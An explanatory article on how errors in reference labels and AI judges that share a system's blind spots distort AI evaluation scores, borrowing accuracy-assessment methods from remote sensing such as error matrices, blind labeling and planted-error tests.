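# Evaluating AI outputs when the reference labels share the evaluator's blind spots

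## Background: reference labels, error matrices and what remote sensing has to do with AI evaluation

Evaluators usually score an AI system by collecting a sample of its outputs, getting a human verdict on each (or looking up an answer that people wrote earlier), and reporting how often the two agree. That verdict or stored answer is the *reference label*, and evaluators treat it as correct when they calculate the score. But people are sometimes wrong, and when they are wrong about the same things as the system, its mistakes count as successes.

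Suppose a model writes a small program to total a company's invoices by month. The code is tidy and confidently explained, but the program drops every invoice dated 29 February. Three reviewers read the code without running it, and all three approve it. The company then trains a second model, an *AI judge*, on thousands of such reviews so that it can take over the reviewing. The AI judge also approves the program. The evaluation report records the program as correct, and it rates the judge as reliable because the judge agreed with the reviewers.

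The *apparent accuracy* is the share of outputs that agree with the reference labels. The *true accuracy* is the share that are correct, which the company in this example has no way to report. The invoice program is a *shared error*, an item on which the reference label and the system (or the AI judge) are wrong in the same way. The cause is a *blind spot*, a kind of item that a judge predictably gets wrong for lack of information, skill or attention. These reviewers may well have had the skill, but they lacked the information that a test run would have given them.

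AI judges have blind spots too. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an AI judge to assign rewards during training, warns that weaker judges may accept very long, incorrect answers, which misleads the model being trained.

Researchers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same criteria as the judge. They agreed with each other 95.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%. The paper takes this as validation. But the judge was given stored right and wrong answers to compare against, so these figures show that it applies those answers much as a person would, not that the answers are right. *Rational Clarification by Assistive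 Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports weaker agreement. Annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 of them ties, and the judge's ranking matched their preference in 41 of the other 57. The paper concludes only that the judge tracks a notion of quality that people recognize, which is about as much as agreement can support.

The problem gets worse as models produce work that people cannot judge well unaided. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to help people judge such work, for instance by giving the reviewer an AI assistant or by having two models argue in front of the reviewer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of code that a reviewer cannot assess just by reading it. It says the ways people introduce systematic error into a model's training include limited attention, cognitive biases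 and flawed reasoning. Anyone testing an oversight method therefore needs a way to find the right answer that does not rely on the reviewer's judgment.

Remote sensing, which maps the Earth from satellites and aircraft, has had a version of this problem for about half a century. Maps made from images are often checked against other images, and the person interpreting the second image may be misled by the same shadow or blur as the mapmaker.

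### Answer keys, direct ratings and two kinds of error

Reference labels come in two kinds. An *answer key* is a stored answer that the output must match. A *direct rating* is a verdict on the output itself, like the approvals of the invoice program. The output can cause a rater's mistake, but it can't change an answer key, which exists before the system answers.

Answer keys can contain many errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-checked collections of photographs in which people had marked the objects that a vision system should find. The re-check raised the number of marked objects by 60% in KITTI, a set of street scenes, and by 40% in COCO, a set of everyday pictures, mostly because the original annotators had missed things. A detector scored against the original labels loses points for finding a car the annotators missed, but not for overlooking it.

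*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looks at image benchmarks built from pictures that models fail on. Selecting pictures this way also brings in some where the model was right and the label was wrong. By one estimate in the paper, 39% of the labels in part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark are wrong. On another benchmark, ImageNet-A, the AI judges flagged only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator considered wrong. Fourteen labels and one annotator are thin evidence, but evaluators should worry about AI judges that accept wrong reference labels.

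How much harm the errors do depends on their pattern. *Random error* scatters, so one reviewer's slip differs from the next reviewer's. *One-directional bias* means that the errors mostly go one way, such as approving wrong outputs and seldom rejecting right ones. Adding reviewers helps with random error and does nothing for a bias that they have in common, as a line of algebra shows. Suppose an output deserves the score *q*, and reviewer *j* gives it *q* + *b* + *e*ⱼ. Here *b* is the bias common to all the reviewers, and *e*ⱼ is reviewer *j*'s own noise, which is zero on average, has variance σ² and is independent of everyone else's. The average over *n* reviewers is *q* + *b* plus the average noise, whose variance is σ²/*n*. So

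mean squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

On a ten-point scale with *b* = 2 and σ = 3, the mean squared error is 13 with one reviewer, 5 with nine and 4.01 with nine hundred, and it never falls below 4. With yes-or-no votes, adding reviewers can even increase the error. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of missing a flaw, a majority vote of three reviewers misses it 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven misses it 92% of the time.

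Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) warn that a larger reference sample does not reduce the bias caused by incorrect labels. Their *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, the current guidelines of an international committee of space agencies, cites a comparison in which 100 places with labels 99% correct gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 places with labels 95% correct.

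### How a land cover map is validated

A land cover map assigns every patch of ground, usually every pixel, to a class such as forest, cropland or water. Nobody can check every patch, so assessors check a sample. Stehman and Foody (2019), in *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, divide this work into three parts.

The *sampling design* determines which places to check. Every place on the map must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, which rules out checking only the places near a road. The chances need not be equal. Validators often sample rare classes more heavily and correct for this afterwards with weights.

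The *response design* is the procedure for giving each place its reference label. It specifies the size of the patch, the evidence (a field visit, an aerial photograph, a sharper satellite image), the rule for turning that evidence into a class, and what counts as agreement with the map. The reference label should be better than the map's label, either because it is based on better data or because somebody interpreted the same data more carefully. Interpreters should work without seeing what the map shows. Advice on who the interpreters should be has changed. In 2019 Stehman and Foody accepted the map's makers as interpreters, since they often have the most expertise. By 2025 Tyukavina and colleagues, including Stehman and Foody, preferred different people where possible.

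The *analysis* turns the labels into estimates with stated uncertainty. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on the whole assessment.

An AI evaluation has the same three parts: someone picks the prompts, a person or program labels the outputs, and someone computes a score. The failure with the invoice program lies entirely in the response design, which is the labelling step. More prompts of the same kind or a more sophisticated score would not have exposed it.

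The centerpiece of the analysis is the *error matrix*, also known as a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates the map's labels against the reference labels. Here is an invented one for a map of forest clearing, with 1,000 places picked at random:

| | Reference: cleared | Reference: not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: cleared | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Map: not cleared | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

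The map and the reference agree on 970 places, or 97%, but a map showing no clearing at all would have scored 95%. Tyukavina and colleagues use a very similar example to argue for reporting accuracy separately for each class.

*Recall* is the share of cleared places that the map marks as cleared, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Remote sensing specialists call it "producer's accuracy", because a mapmaker wants to know how much of the clearing the map captures. *Precision* is the share of places marked as cleared that are cleared, 40 out of 60, or 67%. They call it "user's accuracy", because someone using the map to find cleared land wants to know how often the marked places are cleared. With TP for true positives (40), FN for false negatives (10) and FP for false positives (20), recall is TP/(TP + FN) and precision is TP/(TP + FP). *Prevalence* is the true share of items that belong to the class of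 interest, here 5% if the reference labels are right.

For an AI judge, the rows become "approved" and "rejected" and the columns "correct output" and "wrong output". Recall is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct outputs it approves. Its *false approval rate* is the share of wrong outputs it approves. If 95% of the outputs are correct, a judge that approves everything has perfect sensitivity and is right 95% of the time, but its false approval rate is 100%.

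All these figures describe reality only if the reference labels in the columns are correct. When those labels are fallible, the figures are apparent values. The standard reading of the matrix ignores this and, as Stehman and Foody point out, counts every disagreement as a map error.

### Why remote sensers avoid the phrase "ground truth"

Many people in the field used to call the reference labels "ground truth", and some still do. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the phrase, partly because people use it for labels that weren't collected on the ground, and partly because reference data always contain errors, even when they come from field surveys. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, calls ground truth a mythical entity and reviews evidence on how often experts agree when they label the same images. In a study of Antarctic ice shelves, they agreed on average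 78% of the time about ponded water and 71% about slush. In a study of a fragmented Amazonian landscape, they agreed 86% of the time overall, but 92.1% for primary forest and only 48.8% for second-growth forest.

(The guidelines put disagreement in the same Amazon study at about 30%, twice the figure that follows from Foody's. One may be counting pairs of experts who differ and the other any case with a dissenter.)

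Disagreement rates are also a poor guide to how much error there is, because they give only a minimum. When two experts label a place differently, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 14 to 29% of cases implies an average error rate of at least 7 to 14.5%. The true rate could be much higher, since experts can agree and be wrong, as Foody notes, and the disagreement rate doesn't include those errors.

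The source of the reference labels also matters. They often come from imagery with a finer resolution than the images used to make the map. This imagery shows more detail, but of the same phenomenon from the same vantage point, and Foody expects errors to fall on the same cases when the two labeling processes are alike. A field visit draws on different attributes of the place, so its errors are more likely to be *independent errors*, meaning that among cases with the same true label, they coincide with the map's errors no more often than expected by chance. Independent errors tend to lower a measured score, while shared errors raise it.

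The parallel with AI evaluation is fairly close. Having a stronger AI judge or a more senior reviewer read the same invoice code corresponds to using the finer image, and running the code on a leap year's invoices corresponds to the field visit.

### Annotators who lean one way

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, measured a one-directional bias in the laboratory. They asked 24 geoinformatics students to mark every small solar panel in aerial photographs of the northern Negev. Results came from individuals, from teams of three who worked separately and then took a majority vote, and from teams in which each member revised the previous member's work. In every arrangement, the students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Precision was higher than recall by 0.05 for individuals and 0.07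 for groups.

Working in groups raised precision by 0.035 but made no significant difference to recall, and voting missed as many panels as successive revision did. This is roughly what the algebra predicts. One student's false alarm is a random error, which the other two outvote. But a panel in deep shade or against a dark roof is hard for all three to spot, and voting cannot recover a panel that nobody marked. The six students with professional annotation experience, averaging 22 months, did no better than the rest, though six is a small group.

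The researchers attributed the undercount to caution, because the students had given high-confidence ratings to 84% of the panels they marked. Poor visibility would also explain much of it. The true undercount may be larger than the measured one, because experts created the gold standard by annotating the same aerial images, and it would omit any panel they all overlooked.

Annotators can over-report as well as under-report. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, studied 187 annotators, most of them high-school students, who graded building damage after hurricanes and other disasters. A committee then settled the final labels. When the committee changed the severity of a grade, it raised the grade in 62.1% of cases for images from crewed aircraft and lowered it in 56.1% of cases for satellite images. So, after the same instruction session, the annotators had more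 often under-reported damage in the aircraft images and over-reported it in the satellite images.

The committee's labels are not verified truth, and the two sets of images covered different disasters and had different annotators. During processing, the researchers also kept the most severe grade when parts of one building had received different grades. This could explain some of the over-reporting in the satellite images, but not the under-reporting in the others.

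A single reviewer could approve, edit or reject each of the annotators' labels before the committee reviewed them. When reviewers changed a label, the committee agreed with them in 83.0% of cases for crewed aircraft and 77.2% for satellites. Most of the committee's own corrections were to buildings whose labels the reviewer had left unchanged.

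## How shared errors change a measured score

Sort the items in a test by whether the system is right and whether the answer key is right. Where the key is right, the score works as intended. Only the items that the key gets wrong can distort it. On those, a system that repeats the key's mistake earns a point it should not have, and a system that answers correctly loses a point it deserved. A system that is wrong in some other way earns nothing and deserves nothing. Therefore

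apparent accuracy − true accuracy = P(system and key give the same wrong answer) − P(system right, key wrong)

where P stands for a share of all the items in the test. This identity holds for any number of possible answers and assumes nothing about how the errors arose.

If an answer key has 10 wrong answers in 100, a system that repeats seven of those mistakes and answers the other three questions correctly will score four points too high. If it repeats only three and answers seven correctly, it will score four points too low. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the number of errors in a key whether a score is too high or too low.

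Many labels allow only two answers, such as cleared or not cleared, correct or wrong. There is then only one way to be wrong, so a system that errs on an item the reference also gets wrong must agree with the reference. Let *r* be the share of all items that the reference gets wrong, and *w* the share of those items that the system gets wrong too. The identity becomes

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = *r*(2*w* − 1)

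and the score is too high exactly when *w* is more than one half. A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to *w*. A system that is right on 95% of all items can still fail on most of the few that defeat the reference, particularly if both depend on the same blurred image or on reading the same code without running it. With independent errors, on the other hand, *w* is just the system's usual error rate, and any system that beats a coin toss on both classes scores too low.

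When items have more than two possible answers, the measured score is too high if the system repeats the reference's mistakes more often than it gets the mislabeled items right. Language models do repeat each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random.

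### One reference, two very different scores

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) quantifies this with a simulation. In one case, 100 of 1,000 items are truly positive (a prevalence of 0.1). The classifier correctly labels 80% of the positives (its recall) and 80% of the negatives (its *specificity*), while the reference correctly labels 90% of each. In AI evaluation, a positive could be a flawed output, the classifier an AI judge looking for flaws, and the reference human raters.

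The reference correctly labels 90 of the 100 actual positives, but it also labels 90 of the 900 actual negatives as positive. It therefore has 180 positive labels instead of 100, regardless of what the classifier predicts.

If the errors are independent, the classifier gets 80% of every group right, no matter what the reference did with that group:

- Of the 90 positives that the reference got right, the classifier calls 72 positive and 18 negative.
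- Of the 10 positives that the reference missed, it calls 8 positive and 2 negative.
- Of the 810 negatives that the reference got right, it calls 648 negative and 162 positive.
- Of the 90 negatives that the reference called positive, it calls 72 negative and 18 positive.

The evaluator's labels and the reference labels are both positive for 72 + 18 = 90 items, which are the apparent true positives. There are also 18 + 72 = 90 apparent false negatives, 8 + 162 = 170 apparent false positives, and 2 + 648 = 650 apparent true negatives.

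For fully shared errors, Foody assumes that the classifier errs on every item that the reference gets wrong. The 90 negatives that the reference labels positive are then among the classifier's 180 false positives, and they count as true positives. That makes 80 + 90 = 170 apparent true positives and leaves 90 apparent false positives. In the same way, 10 of the classifier's 20 false negatives count as true negatives.

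| | Truth | Apparent, independent errors | Apparent, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| False positives | 180 | 170 | 90 |
| False negatives | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| True negatives | 720 | 650 | 730 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The identity gives the same accuracies. With independent errors, both sources are wrong on 20 items and the classifier alone is right on 80, so the score is 60 items too low. With fully shared errors, both are wrong on 100 items and the classifier alone is right on none, so the score is 100 items too high. The score is correct when 50 errors are shared, 30 more than expected by chance.

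The most misleading figure is precision. Someone who trusted the shared-error column would expect about two in three flagged items to be real positives, when fewer than one in three is. Precision also rises a little with independent errors, because the reference contains so many spurious positives that some of the classifier's false alarms land on them. (Foody concludes that independent errors lower all four of the basic measures, precision included. The simulations themselves show that precision can go either way, depending on prevalence.)

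Fully shared errors are an extreme case. This reference also errs at the same rate on both classes, so for a rare class it produces many more false alarms than misses. Raters who approve too readily miss more flaws than they falsely flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, human raters miss half of the flaws and raise no false alarms, and a judge trained on their verdicts reproduces them exactly. Measured against those verdicts, the judge's accuracy is 100%, only five points above its true accuracy of 95%. Its measured recall is also 100%, but it finds only half of the flaws.

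A different summary statistic does not help. Some researchers recommend the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), on the grounds that it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a coin toss scores 0. Foody scored a classifier with no skill (recall and specificity both 0.5) against a reference with errors in 30% of its labels, all of which the classifier also made. The apparent MCC reached 0.65. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the apparent matrix has 400 true positives, 400 true negatives and 100 of each kind of error, which gives an MCC of 0.60 and an accuracy of 80%. A classifier that really was 80% accurate on each class would produce the same four counts against a perfect reference, so no formula that uses only those counts can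 distinguish the two classifiers.

An earlier simulation in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (Foody, 2010) showed that a 10% error in the reference lowered a change map's apparent recall by 18.5% if the errors were independent of the map's errors, and raised it by 12.3% if the two were correlated. Both figures follow, as percentage points, if 20% of the landscape changed, the map is 80% right and the reference is 90% right. The true recall is then 80%, and the apparent recall is 61.5% with independent errors and 92.3% with correlated errors.

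### Rare classes

Reference errors distort results most when the class of interest is rare, because even a low false alarm rate among many negatives can produce more false positives than there are real positives. In one simulation in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, positives make up 1% of cases and the reference labels are 86% correct on each class. The labels correctly mark 0.86% of all cases as positive and wrongly mark another 13.86%. The class therefore appears to make up 14.7% of cases, almost 15 times its real share.

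Apparent recall can also fall sharply. The map in this simulation truly finds 85% of the class, but with independent errors it appears to find as little as 15% when the class is very rare, because nearly every positive in the ground data is then spurious. The map correctly marks 85% of those spurious cases as negative, and the assessor counts them as misses. Even with ground data that are 95% correct, apparent recall is only 26% at a prevalence of 1%, because 84% of the reference positives are still spurious.

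Shared errors can inflate a measured score even when the reference data are very accurate. In a scenario based on published error rates for a global map of surface water, water covers 3% of the area, and the ground data are 96.25% correct for water and 99.98% correct for everything else. If the errors in the map and the ground data are correlated, the measured recall is nearly 89% when the true recall is 85%.

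In AI evaluation, the rare class is often the failure that evaluators worry about most, such as dangerous medical advice. Overcautious raters would make it look far too common, as in the 1% example, while raters who overlook it would make it look too rare. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, and raters miss 60% of them and flag no safe ones, the measured rate is 0.4%.

### Raters who approve too much

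Direct ratings fit the same scheme. The apparent accuracy is now the approval rate, and it is too high when the raters approve more wrong outputs than they reject right ones. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, *s* the rater's sensitivity and β the rater's false approval rate. As Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out for AI judges,

approval rate = *s*θ + β(1 − θ)

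and the formula is just as valid for people. A rater with a purely one-directional bias never rejects a correct output. Then *s* = 1 and

approval rate = θ + (1 − θ)β

so each approved mistake adds to the score and nothing offsets it.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge that feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Measured against those labels, most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of the judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

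Few people would have noticed, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With *s* = 0.96 and β = 0.75, the formula gives an approval rate of 94.4% for a system that is right 92.5% of the time, which is about two points too high. But the same judge would approve 85.5% of the outputs of a system that is right half the time, so a judge that looks well calibrated on a good system can still fail to identify a bad one.

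If a rater also rejects some correct outputs, strong systems can score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The two errors cancel when the system's true accuracy, θ, is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The raw score is too high for systems below that accuracy and too low for systems above it, so weak and strong systems look more alike than they are.

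### Can reference errors reverse a ranking?

Evaluators who accept that their scores are somewhat inaccurate may still trust how those scores rank the systems. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), a large set of engineering questions with reference answers written by a language model, defends those answers by arguing that systematic errors in them "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings."

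Two systems keep their true order when a rater has the same sensitivity *s* and false approval rate β for both, and *s* is greater than β. Their approval rates then differ by (*s* − β)(θ₁ − θ₂), which is smaller than the true gap in accuracy, θ₁ − θ₂. Choi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false approval rate of 0.402 for GPT-5.5 as a judge of answers to questions with images. At those rates, a true gap of ten points would be measured as 4.4 points.

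But β can differ between systems because it depends on what their mistakes look like. Suppose raters never reject correct work. System A is right on 60% of its tasks, and its mistakes are so polished that raters approve half of them, so it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. System B is right on 70%, but its mistakes are clumsy and raters approve only a tenth of them, so it scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. The worse system scores seven points higher because only caught mistakes lower a score, and raters catch mistakes in 20% of A's outputs and 27% of B's.

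Errors in an answer key can also reverse a ranking. Against a key that is 90% correct, a system that repeats all of the key's errors and makes no others scores 100%, while a perfect system scores 90%. In the engineering benchmark, GPT-5 Mini wrote the reference answers, and GPT-5, from the same company, came first among the seven models tested. GPT-5 may well have been the best of the seven, but the scores cannot separate skill from similarity to GPT-5 Mini. The paper also argues that if a reference answer had been wrong, at least one of three leading models would have given a different answer and lost marks. This assumes that the three models do not all share the error, which is what needs checking.

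Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which two AI judges reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Their sensitivity exceeded their false approval rate by only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. They underrated Gemma as well as overrating Qwen, whereas the rater in the invented example had only an approval bias, but in both cases the rater's error rates differed between the systems. On the mathematics questions, where the two models were practically level, the same judges put Gemma about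 four points behind.

The problem also affects comparisons of one model under different conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two conditions' signed errors, where a signed error is false positives minus false negatives as a share of all items. In its experiment, six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims. The scorer seemed good on a balanced sample of 288 responses, with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

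In a separate set of matched cases, the scorer labeled claims as unsupported 9.3 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. With the reference rater's labels, the gap was 2.3 points, which is consistent with no difference. In all three comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same with both sets of labels. The reference rater was itself a language model. Each false positive rate is based on at most 38 responses, so some of the wide range in those rates may be noise.

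### When the system is better than its reference

A perfect system never repeats the answer key's mistakes, so it loses a point on every item the key gets wrong, and its score equals the key's accuracy. On the part of ImageNet-Hard where an estimated 39% of the labels are wrong, it would score about 61%. When raters judge outputs directly, a perfect system's score equals the raters' sensitivity, which is the share of correct outputs they approve. If they approve all correct work, the system loses no points.

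A score above the answer key's accuracy is a bad sign, because a system can only reach it by repeating some of the key's mistakes. For example, a system that scores 97% against a key that is 95% correct must repeat the key's mistakes on at least 2% of the items.

A system can be more accurate than its reference and still score too high. Suppose each item has two possible answers, the reference is wrong on 10% of items, and the system is wrong on 8%, all of them among that 10%. The system then scores 98%, although its true accuracy is 92%. Its score is certain to fall below its true accuracy only when it makes fewer than half as many errors as the reference, because it must then be right on most of the items that the reference gets wrong. In practice, this seems to happen even when the system makes more errors than that. Kim and colleagues scored language models against another model's answers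 and found that, in each case, models more accurate than the one supplying the answers were underrated.

Faults in a benchmark or its grading can account for nearly all the errors counted against a model. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions from six advanced physics benchmarks. On three that draw on public sources, they reviewed 152 cases that the original evaluation had counted as errors by the model GPT-5.6-Sol. They traced 148 to faults in the benchmark or the grading, and four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key expressed the same quantity as √6*P*/18.

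The experts repaired 29 of the 50 condensed matter theory problems in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions.

On four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. They could find items where the model was right and the key was wrong, but not items where both gave the same wrong answer, because those had counted as successes. The audit therefore corrected only errors that had lowered the model's scores on those four benchmarks, so the corrected scores may be too high. The restriction did not apply to CMT-Benchmark, which makes its result more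 convincing.

The faults also affected some models more than others. On PHYBench, one of the six benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5% before the corrections. Afterwards, both scored about 90%. Choosing the questions based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures may have favored it somewhat, but a grader that cannot recognize equivalent formulas will also mark down some ways of writing an answer more than others.

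Easier tests have the same problem once models have nearly mastered them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned a range of such benchmarks and found that on most of them, wrong labels and bad questions accounted for the majority of the models' recorded errors. The models still made some real mistakes on the cleaned versions, but as a system improves, errors in the answer key will make up a growing share of its recorded failures.

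### Is it enough for the reference to be more accurate than the system?

The remote sensing rule that reference data should be more accurate than the map does nothing, as *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* objects, to remove the bias from the errors that remain. The identity shows how large that bias can be. Here is what a system that is truly right 85% of the time, on each of two classes, would score against three references that all meet the requirement:

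| Accuracy of the reference | Score with independent errors | Score with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 75.2% | 99% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 84.3% | 86% |

With shared errors, a less accurate reference gives a higher score. A team that improved its reference's accuracy from 86% to 95% would see the score fall by nine points, and might well conclude that the system had got worse.

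The corresponding advice for AI judges is to use a judge stronger than the models it grades. Kim and colleagues in effect tested this, and their judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. The inflation was often greater for models from the judge's own company.

When a system disagrees with a more accurate reference, the reference is right more often than the system, so siding with it is sensible if nothing else is known. This follows because the reference's accuracy minus the system's always equals the share of items on which only the reference is right minus the share on which only the system is right. This reasoning doesn't cover shared errors, because on those items the system and the reference agree.

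It makes sense to compare the reference's error rate, *r*, with the precision the evaluation needs. A score can be off by as much as *r* in either direction, so the gap between two systems can be off by as much as 2*r*. With a reference that is 95% correct, that is ten points, so the reference cannot, on its own, settle which of two systems is better when their scores are five points apart. An evaluator who cannot reduce *r* enough has to find out how often the reference and each system are wrong on the same items.

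## Checking whether the labels and the system fail on the same items

Counting shared errors requires items with known true answers, and most evaluators have few. Before counting, they can learn a good deal by comparing the information available to the labelers and the system, hiding the system's answers from the labelers, and planting errors to see which ones go undetected.

### A record of what each source had to work with

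The easiest check is to keep a written record. For each source of labels, the evaluator notes the information, tools, time and instructions the labeler had, does the same for the system and any AI judge, and marks whatever they have in common. For the invoice program, the record would show that neither the reviewers nor the AI judge ran the code, and that the judge's standards came from the reviewers.

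Stehman and Foody ask map assessors to record much the same things: who the interpreters were and how they were trained, which images they used and the dates of those images, the rules for assigning a class from the evidence, and whether the interpreters knew the map's label. They also ask whether the interpreters knew how the assessors had divided up the sample. An interpreter who knows that the sample contains 50 places from each class may unintentionally assign each label about 50 times. Similarly, a rater who has been told that half of the outputs are flawed could unintentionally mark about half of them as flawed.

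Sources that look separate can still share an input. *V.2 Accuracy of data*, a page from Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO), compares ground temperatures in the Namibian desert measured by two different satellite instruments. The two sets of measurements looked very similar, but both were on average more than 4 kelvin too low compared with weather station readings, because their similar algorithms used wrong values for how well the ground radiates heat. A good record of how the measurements were produced would have shown that the algorithms were similar, but not that the values were wrong.

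The record will have gaps for language models, because companies disclose little about how they train them. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### Labels made before anyone sees the output

Interpreters who label places to check a map are supposed to work without seeing the map's classes, and this can make a large difference to the estimated accuracy. *CESBIO OSO 2016 Final Validation Report* (Lhernould, 2018) describes a validation of a French land cover map in which interpreters labeled 1,428 places from online imagery. They could see the outline of each mapped patch but not its class, and the map's estimated accuracy was 81.4%. A second interpreter, who could see the map's class, then reviewed every place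 where the label and the map disagreed, and the estimate rose to 91.7%.

Some of that rise was justified. For example, the first interpreter had labeled one field cropland, but it could equally have been temporary grassland, which was the map's label. But when both labels seemed plausible, the rules favored the map, and nobody rechecked the places where the map and the first interpreter had agreed, so the review could only raise the score. It removed cases where the map was right and the reference wrong, but left every shared error in place. The physics audit had much the same effect on the benchmarks where it examined only a model's failures. A fairer review would include a random sample of the agreements and hide from the reviewers which places those were.

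People who see an AI system's answer first tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. All five annotators chose the suggested theme for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unaided, and for 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

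The annotators who saw suggestions were no faster but more confident. The task is subjective, so some of the adopted suggestions may have been good ones that unaided annotators had overlooked. Even so, an F1 of 0.79 is weak evidence of GPT-4's performance when GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels used to score it. Experts seem to be susceptible too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions.

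Blind labeling works unchanged for an answer key, because people can write the key before the system answers. Direct ratings are harder to blind, because the rater has to see the output. The evaluator can still hide the AI judge's verdict, the other raters' verdicts and the name of the model. Raters can also commit to some answers of their own before seeing the output. For example, a reviewer of the invoice program could work out the monthly totals for a small set of invoices before opening the code.

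In a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, so someone else should probably make the corrections. Participants who were skeptical of AI also caught errors more reliably, so the raters' attitudes belong in the written record.

Hiding the system's output from labelers keeps them from copying it but gives them no new information, so they can still miss the same errors. For example, two people who read the same code separately can both fail to notice that it mishandles leap days.

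### Planting errors

An evaluator can test which errors raters miss by taking outputs believed to be correct, putting a known error into some of them, and mixing these with the unaltered ones without telling the raters. The *catch rate* is the share of outputs with planted errors that the raters reject, which is one minus their false approval rate on errors of that kind. The evaluator also needs to measure how often raters reject the unaltered outputs, because a rater who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

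An overall catch rate can hide large differences between small and large errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with the rate falling from 55% for ratings that were off by four points to 41% for three and 29% for two. They also raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings after noticing an error, revising them in 21% of cases where the AI rating was wrong and 17% where it was right. An evaluator should decide in advance whether a catch means disagreeing with the AI rating or revising one's own.

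Real errors can be much harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a program that decides whether to release or withhold a language model's answers to questions about a database. The test included eight kinds of planted error, 60 of each. Fixed rules withheld every error of the four kinds they were written for, and checks by an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of the others. But the program withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

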